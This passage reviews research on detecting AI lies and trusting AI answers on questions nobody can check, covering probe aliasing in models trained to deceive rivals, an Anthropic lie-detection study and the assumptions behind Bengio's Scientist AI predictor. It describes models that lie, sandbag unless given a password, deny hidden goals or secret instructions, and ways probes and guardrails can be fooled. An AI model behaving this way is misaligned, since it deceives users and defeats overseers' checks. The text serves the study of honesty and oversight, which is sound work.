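Suppose somebody trains a probe to detect the secret bit, using only conversations with allies. The bit and the expected answer are always the same in these conversations, so training a probe to detect the expected answer would use the same data and labels and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the secret bit must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the expected answer.

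Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when rivals asked. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test conversations. The activations therefore still contained the secret bit, and the first probe had detected the expected answer almost perfectly.

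The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. It still shows that activations can contain information about the truth even when a probe's AUROC is near zero.

A probe trained only on allies does not always learn to detect the expected answer. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, these probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models where such a probe was almost completely wrong at the last layer, it was perfect at some earlier layers. This agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found about middle layers.

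Another of Jayabahu's experiments compares two probes with the same record on Llama-3.1-8B, which received various instructions to deceive rivals but no extra training. Jayabahu tested both probes on one version of the instructions. One probe had been trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were right about every test conversation with an ally, but their AUROCs in conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. As with the two retinal classifiers, the conversations with allies gave no reason to expect either probe to be better.

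Training on rivals as well solves the problem in the game, but it requires cases where the model lies and somebody knows the truth. Jayabahu acknowledges that people monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying may have no such cases. The secret bit also appears in the model's instructions, so a probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

To address the second difficulty, Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, the instructions may give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a version of Gemma that was only told to deceive, a probe trained on both allies and rivals did no better than chance up to layer 16 but was perfect at deeper layers. This is evidence that the probe was not simply reading the text of the instructions. However, no model in these experiments learned to lie reliably about a bit it had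 to work out.

Some probes trained on two of the four wordings of this task transferred well to the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 at the deeper layers. But probes trained on the original game could fail badly when the model had to work out the bit, with an AUROC as low as 0.282 in one case. Probes trained on the new task itself were again perfect at the deeper layers. The probes that failed had learned from labelled lies, but even this training did not guarantee that they would detect the truth in a closely related task.

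It is too early to say how often aliasing explains failures outside this game. According to Jayabahu's review of other work, probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception in 2025. In a 2026 study of four models, the average AUROC for probes tested outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after the models were trained further. Jayabahu claims only that such a figure cannot by itself show that a model has stopped representing the truth, and doesn't claim that aliasing caused the drop.

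### Catching lies without knowing the answers

Methods that never use the right answers matter most for uncheckable questions. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested many such methods at the AI company Anthropic. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The methods could learn from unrelated examples, such as ordinary true and false statements, but not from the labelled answers to the test questions, which only the researchers had.

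They used versions of Anthropic's Claude models in five situations:

- A role in the model's instructions gives it an incentive to lie.
- The model answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose.
- A model solves maths problems well if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model.
- A model obeys secret instructions in a simple cipher but denies having received any.
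- A model has a hidden goal, which it denies when somebody asks about it.

To count a wrong answer as a lie, the researchers needed evidence that the model knew the correct one. They included a multiple-choice question only if the model answered it correctly when the user showed no harmful purpose. With the cipher, the model could follow new secret instructions, so it must have been able to read them.

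The evidence was less clear for the maths problems. The researchers let the model continue each conversation by writing the user's next message. It acknowledged an error after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. Acknowledgements were only about twice as likely after wrong solutions, which is some evidence that the model recognised its mistakes, though not very strong evidence.

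Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. The best training method, which taught a model to answer honestly even when the user encouraged it to deceive, raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. These improvements are large given that the training had nothing to do with the test questions, but the models still answered dishonestly about a third of the time.

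Detecting lies was harder to improve. Asking a model whether its own earlier statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version with honesty training gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both. Wang and colleagues note that the models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently when questioned later. A model that had learned both might be harder to catch.

The experiment resembles real use more closely than most because the methods had no access to the answers. But the researchers needed the answers to discover that honesty training works better than truth probes. Choosing a method for uncheckable questions based on this result assumes that the ranking would be the same for those questions. Rankings of this kind can change. In Wu and colleagues' study, the most reliable source of confidence on maths was not the most reliable on factual questions.

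### From stand-in questions to uncheckable ones

In all these experiments, the right answers were missing only from the training. Somebody knew them, or no one could have measured the results. To see what this implies, consider three hypotheses about a method of training:

- It produces systems that are reliable on all questions (40% probability).
- It produces systems that are reliable on everything people can check, including subjects left out of training, but not on uncheckable questions (30%).
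- It produces systems that are reliable only on the subjects in their training (30%).

Poor performance by such a system on a subject left out of its training would refute the first two hypotheses. Good performance would refute the third and raise the probability that the system is reliable on all questions from 40% to 57% (40/70). Success on ten more subjects would leave that probability at 57%, because the two remaining hypotheses both predict that success. Tests on withheld answers can therefore give us strong reason to distrust a method, but success on them can raise our confidence only to a limit set by our prior.

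The second hypothesis is plausible, and Christiano recognised the problem in his own example. A language model's training text includes many remarks about French by people who speak it well. A model that imitates these speakers could do very well on tone, even if it has no general tendency to report what it takes to be true. When no human knows the answer, the model has nobody suitable to imitate.

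Christiano suggested reducing this problem by using a subject on which the model has read no human commentary. For example, one could train a model both to play Go and to answer questions in English, then ask it about its own games. Good answers to a kind of question left out of training would be harder to explain as imitation. But expert players would still have to grade the answers, so the experiment could only cover questions that experts can judge.

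Experiments can also test directly whether a system imitates the people who labeled its training data. Researchers could train a system with labels from people who make known mistakes, then ask it questions those people would get wrong. If it answers correctly, it is not simply imitating them. This would be valuable evidence, because such imitation is an especially plausible way for a system to go wrong. But the system might still be imitating better-informed people whose writing was in its training text.

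Recent models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so their behaviour could depend on whether anyone will check their answers. This raises the prior probability of restricted hypotheses.

Probes have the same difficulties. If developers use a probe to decide whether to believe an AI system about uncheckable questions, they also have to decide whether to believe the probe, and its own record contains only questions with known answers. They could check the probe with another method, but that method would also need a record.

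Jayabahu's remedy doesn't end this regress, because somebody had to know the truth to label the lies. Labelled lies can distinguish the truth from the expected answer, but a probe trained on them might still detect what a well-informed person would believe, as the reporter in the diamond example might.

If probes recover nearly as much of the truth on hard questions as on easy ones, perhaps they will do nearly as well on slightly harder questions that nobody can answer. The results of Mallen and colleagues give this some support, because their probes did better, on average across many subjects, in more capable models. But the trend would have to continue beyond what people know, and that may be where a system that imitates people starts to fail.

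How much a system's track record shows about unchecked questions depends largely on why nobody can check them. If the only obstacle is that checking them all would take too much work, a random sample represents the rest very well. But if nobody understands the subject, every question with a known answer differs from the ones we care about in a way that could well affect how the system answers.

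## The Scientist AI predictor and the assumptions its accuracy rests on

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build an AI system that reports what is probably true instead of what people would say. He and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly formal argument for its accuracy and safety. The system takes a statement and a context, both in ordinary language, and returns the probability that the statement is true. People could ask it about things that nobody can check, so the argument has to include a reason to expect accurate answers to those questions.

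### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn from text as it stands, so the more often the text claims that the Earth is flat, the more likely they are to repeat it. In the Scientist AI design, a program first rewrites all the text as two kinds of record. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, although it is true that he wrote it.

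The truth of the original claim then becomes a latent variable. When the system explains why somebody claimed X, "X is true" must be one of the possible explanations, alongside others such as the speaker's motives. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, and the predictor gives each a probability. Users can later ask whether X is true, which is a different question from whether somebody would say X.

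Suppose ten websites claim that a herbal remedy works, and the system initially gives the remedy a 50% chance of working. Each site has a 90% chance of making the claim if the remedy works and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If the sites decide independently, the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.6)^10 ≈ 58, and the probability that the remedy works rises to 98%. If nine sites copied the tenth, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%. If all ten would make the claim whether or not the remedy works, the probability stays at 50%. The system therefore needs a good theory of why people make the claims it has on record.

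### The predictor, the posterior and the truth

The predictor is trained to give each statement its Bayesian posterior probability. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact depends on others. It is meant to be broad, for example by giving more weight to shorter programs. The predictor can be wrong because it differs from the posterior or because the posterior differs from the truth. The table shows both possibilities for a large group of unchecked statements.

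| Predictor's probability | Posterior probability | Share true | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Nothing |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | Training did not reach the posterior |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | The prior or the data were misleading |

The design has an advantage in addressing the gap between predictor and posterior. A prior and a dataset together determine a posterior probability for nearly every question, whereas a set of checked answers alone implies nothing about the right answers to other questions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, across all the questions the system can take. A predictor that matched the posterior on checked questions but departed from it elsewhere would then score worse than the posterior. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that training scores an honest system and an evaluation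 simulator equally, but this objective would score them differently if the simulator's answers differed from the posterior.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the training algorithm cannot compare each answer with it. Instead, it checks whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other and with the data. Only the posterior is consistent with all three of the prior, the data and the laws of probability, but training can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of answers and data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the training objective must achieve and leave how to approximate the posterior efficiently to future work.

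Their theorems also do not settle how far the posterior is from the truth. They write that whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers is a separate question. They make two assumptions that would narrow the gap between the posterior and the truth as data accumulates. The first is that the prior includes a correct causal model, and the second is that the growing dataset eventually contains as much information about the causal model as all observable facts together would.

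Neither assumption is enough for things nobody can observe, such as people's intentions. If two causal models agree about every observable fact but disagree about intentions, no amount of data will change their relative odds from those in the prior. The posterior therefore has the same problem as a track record. Suppose footage of the vault fits an untouched diamond and a flawless screen equally well, and the prior favours the untouched diamond by 9 to 1. The posterior probability that the diamond is there is then 90%. If thieves have used such a screen in half of these cases, a predictor that perfectly matches the posterior is off by 40 percentage points.

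In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes a way to turn uncertain questions into ones with definite answers. Whether an action will cause harm next year is uncertain, but the statement that the posterior probability of harm lies between 90% and 95% is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine that probability. A system with enough computing power could work out which. It would learn only about the posterior, so this method does not bring the posterior closer to the truth.

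### From observed to unobserved statements

Several premises are supposed to let the system apply what it learns from its data to other statements. One requires every future variable to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable (Requirement 3.32). For example, a ball dropped next year will fall under the same law as one dropped last year, so forecasts have to use what past data revealed about that law.

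This is a reasonable assumption about physics, but it excludes less than it seems to. A single mechanism that took the date as an input could make all emeralds grue. Past and future emeralds would share that mechanism, so it satisfies the assumption, and only the prior's preference for short programs makes it less probable. Similarly, the mechanism that produces an AI system's answers could take as an input whether a human can check them.

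The requirement also distinguishes the future from the past, but the problem with track records is about what has been observed, and past variables include unobserved causes of the data. For example, a politician's intentions next year may share a mechanism with politicians' intentions last year, but nobody directly observed those either.

Another assumption (4.10) is that latent facts will play a central part in the causal models with the highest posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually cause people's beliefs, which cause what they say. A single fact can therefore explain many statements in different places and languages. Facts also constrain one another, whereas records of what two people said can both be accurate even if the two statements contradict each other.

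Suppose, for example, that 90 people have written that a compound is toxic and 10 laboratories have measured toxic effects. We can score explanations of these records in bits, where making a record twice as probable earns one bit and the length of the explanation is subtracted. The explanation that the compound is toxic, and that this caused both the opinions and the measurements, takes 55 bits to state and makes each of the 100 records twice as probable, so it scores 45. The explanation that people merely believe the compound is toxic takes 50 bits to state and makes only the 90 opinions twice as probable, so it scores 40. The factual explanation is 5 bits ahead, which is odds of 32 to 1. Without the laboratory results, it would be 5 bits behind.

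The argument is thus strongest in subjects where measurements exist. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that most data outside mathematics and science consists of communication acts, so the factual form of a question may not work in subjects such as history or psychology. They reply that the system must assign a probability to "X is true" every time it explains a claim that X, so it gets practice in every subject. They also expect the grammar of ordinary language to help it apply the distinction between facts and claims to new subjects. But in a subject without measurements, the training signal for these probabilities comes mainly from how well they help to explain what people said. Bengio and colleagues describe these premises as empirical and in need of testing, not as proven results.

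If opinions were the only evidence, a good posterior would often be uncertain whether the compound is toxic, which would do little harm. It would be worse if the predictor took "the compound is toxic" to mean that someone believes it is toxic. To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will not confidently reject the intended meaning of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so (Assumption 4.11). They argue that a variable with an unintended meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and measurements, and would take more bits to describe.

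The assumption is weaker than full understanding but could still be useful. Suppose the system has good evidence that a thief has used a flawless screen, and gives only a 5% probability that the diamond is in the vault. Someone then asks whether the diamond is "safe", meaning that it is in the vault. The word might also mean that the diamond looks safe to anyone who checks, which is certain. The system's answer depends on how much weight it gives each meaning. If it weights them equally, its answer is 52.5%, which should worry the owner. If it gives the intended meaning a weight of only 1%, its answer is about 99%, which gives the owner no warning.

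When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned this kind of drift in meaning. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen but cannot completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the meanings of the system's variables match a normal language model's interpretation of them. Such tests could catch large errors in meaning, but they are less likely to catch a confusion between truth and human belief, because a normal language model also learned from what people believe.

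### Convergence on the questions people ask

The remaining premise is about the questions that users will ask once the system is in use. Let Q be the predictor's probability for a statement after t steps of training, and P the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues assume (Assumption 4.13) that

share of questions in use with |Q − P| > δ → 0 as t grows,

where the margin δ itself shrinks to zero. From this they derive a property they call epistemic caution, which means that the predictor is rarely confident when the posterior is not. They define a failure set for each value of a number ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a question belongs to the set if the predictor gives more than 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%, or less than 5% where the posterior gives more than 10%.

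| Predictor | Posterior | In the failure set? |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | Yes |
| 3% | 12% | Yes |
| 97% | 92% | No, because the posterior is above 90% |
| 94% | 50% | No, because the predictor is below 95% |
| 99% | 99%, though half of such statements are false | No, because the posterior is just as confident |

The proof that failures become rare (Proposition 4.14) takes three steps.

1. For any question in the failure set, the predictor and the posterior differ by more than 5 points.
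2. As training continues, δ falls below 5 points. From then on, every question in the failure set is also one on which the difference exceeds δ.
3. By assumption, the share of such questions goes to zero, so the share of questions in the failure set does too.

The proof is correct, but it assumes the step from checked to unchecked questions. It assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions in use, including those nobody has checked or could check. In the vault example, a human simulator might answer 99% where the posterior, which allows for hidden screens, gives 85%. That question would belong to the failure set. If such questions made up a fixed share of those in use, assuming convergence would amount to assuming that training does not produce a human simulator. Believing the assumption requires a separate reason to think that the training objective penalises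 such answers.

Even if the assumption is true, it applies only in the long run. Suppose the predictor still fails on one question in 1,000 when its developers stop training it. If one question in 1,000 concerns a catastrophic action, the predictor may fail on every one of those. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training, and they recommend a safety margin. For example, if the predictor is usually within 2 percentage points of the posterior and the limit on the probability of harm is 5%, people should accept only answers below 3%.

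The assumption also keeps the mix of questions fixed while the predictor improves. This may be realistic for people asking about medicine, but it is less realistic when an AI agent proposes actions and the predictor decides which ones are safe, since the agent may keep searching until it finds a harmful action that the predictor approves. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that an agent trained separately could exploit such errors. He proposes training the agent and the predictor together, and keeping the agent away from questions on which the predictor is unsure of its answer. The 2026 paper leaves both hostile questions and the safety of such agents for later work.

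### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues make a separate safety argument about what training might produce before it reaches the posterior. The predictor would work behind a guardrail, which estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. With a limit of 1, for example, a predictor that isn't dangerous could raise the probability of a harm from 1% to at most 2.7%.

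The argument works like a prior over predictors. Before training, developers set a network's parameters at random, and this gives every possible predictor some probability. Bengio and colleagues sort the predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. They then prove that, at every stage of training,

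probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most R_shell × C_bad, so the average over all bands is too.

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability |
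|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1 (no information) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that all serve the same end. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 turns each. A guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns to allow this. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

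The figure depends heavily on errors being independent. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here too. Random networks would almost never answer thousands of questions correctly, but trained ones can, because training rewards right answers and one mechanism can produce thousands of them. A single mechanism can also produce thousands of errors. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band reads "harm" as "harm that somebody will report", it would misjudge every turn whose damage nobody notices, and R_shell could be around 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading would usually conflict with other statements, and that the objective penalises such conflicts. They also admit that the bound is weaker if the objective hardly penalises the kind of errors that cause harm.

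They expect C_bad to be small because training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. A system that was still rewarded for accurate forecasts after its release could earn more reward by manipulating people into giving it more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict. The Scientist AI instead learns only from a fixed set of past data. When a forecast could influence the event it predicts, as a trusted election forecast might, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible answer. Separate code with explicit rules then chooses which answer to publish.

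The formal version of this condition requires training to treat equally probable futures alike. In one of their examples, each forecast nudges a number up or down, and every future has a mirror image in which up and down trade places. A predictor that treats mirror images alike cannot steer the number to 10 from both sides, since it would have to steer it equally towards −10. It could still steer it to zero, which is its own mirror image. (The requirement applies to the training process. A partly trained predictor may still make lopsided errors.)

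Removing rewards for consequences eliminates one reason training might favour dangerous predictors, but others may remain. If training favours simple networks, and a network with a wrong interpretation of "harm" is simpler than one with the right interpretation, C_bad could be large even without rewards for consequences. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that accidental correlations of this general kind are possible. They suggest comparing predictors with similar scores to see whether features visible to the training algorithm predict which ones are dangerous. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice.

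The bound also has limited coverage. Its definition of "dangerous" measures the risk of harm by the posterior, so a predictor that matches the posterior counts as safe even if the posterior assigns too little probability to a harm. The bound also does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes that are not directed at a common goal. Another condition is that a guardrail using the posterior itself would be safe over a whole period of use, which does not follow from checking each answer separately. For example, if 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and their effects add up, the odds rise about 22,000-fold.

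LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result, that the system becomes safe in the limit if the predictor converges to the posterior and a guardrail using the posterior is safe. This result again relies on the assumption of convergence.

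### Knowledge the system doesn't report

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his design partly avoids the problem of eliciting latent knowledge because its latent variables are sentences. In the vault example, nobody knows which of the video model's numbers represent the diamond, but the Scientist AI has a variable named "the diamond is in the vault" that people can ask about directly.

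The Explainer also has to state the reasons for a conclusion, and the predictor gives each of them a probability. Suppose it gives 95% to "nobody entered the vault", 99% to the diamond being safe if nobody entered, and 40% to it being safe if somebody did. The overall probability that the diamond is safe must then be 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 96%. If the predictor gives 70% instead, the training objective penalises the inconsistency. This makes it harder for the Explainer to give reasons unrelated to the conclusion. However, a system that is wrong about whether anybody entered can still avoid this penalty if its probabilities are consistent with each other.

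Bengio and colleagues admit that the network may still contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, but Bengio argues that this is tolerable for safety. He expects that, with enough data and computation, the system might say "unknown" about things it could have worked out, but its confident answers would be trustworthy. A cautious user could then refuse any action that the system does not confidently call safe. This is sensible if the system really errs only by being too cautious. The only formal support for that condition is the proposition about epistemic caution, so it depends on the assumption of convergence and on the posterior being right.

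### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for anyone who builds the system:

- Read samples of the Explainer's reasons to see whether facts about the world play a central part in them.
- Ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person would say, and check that the answers fit together in different contexts.
- Reword or translate a statement and check that its probability stays the same.
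- Check that the predictor respects contradictions and logical consequences.
- Ask factual questions in subjects where the training data consisted mostly of people's claims.

Most of these tests check consistency, so they can reveal a faulty predictor but cannot show that its answers are true. The last test is more informative if the testers know the answers. For example, they could remove all clinical measurements from the training data, keep what people have said about medicines, and compare the system's answers with trial results. Like other experiments with withheld answers, this would cover only questions that somebody can check.

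Failures are also hard to interpret. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose a Scientist AI trained only on earlier documents gave 95% to the old theory. It might have imitated the doctors, or the evidence available at the time might have supported them. To tell which, we would have to know the posterior, which nobody can calculate. The test measures how far the predictor is from the truth. That distance combines the gap between the predictor and the posterior, which the paper argues about, with the gap between the posterior and the truth, which it leaves open.

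For the safety bound, Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said a working prototype was still planned. LawZero intends to train small models from scratch and also to adapt existing language models. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the work as under way, with each component being tested at increasing scale. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, but Bengio says the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. Such a model has already learned to continue text as people would before it sees any records that separate claims from facts. Even if it did well on the tests, it might still be imitating people, but in the form used to state facts.
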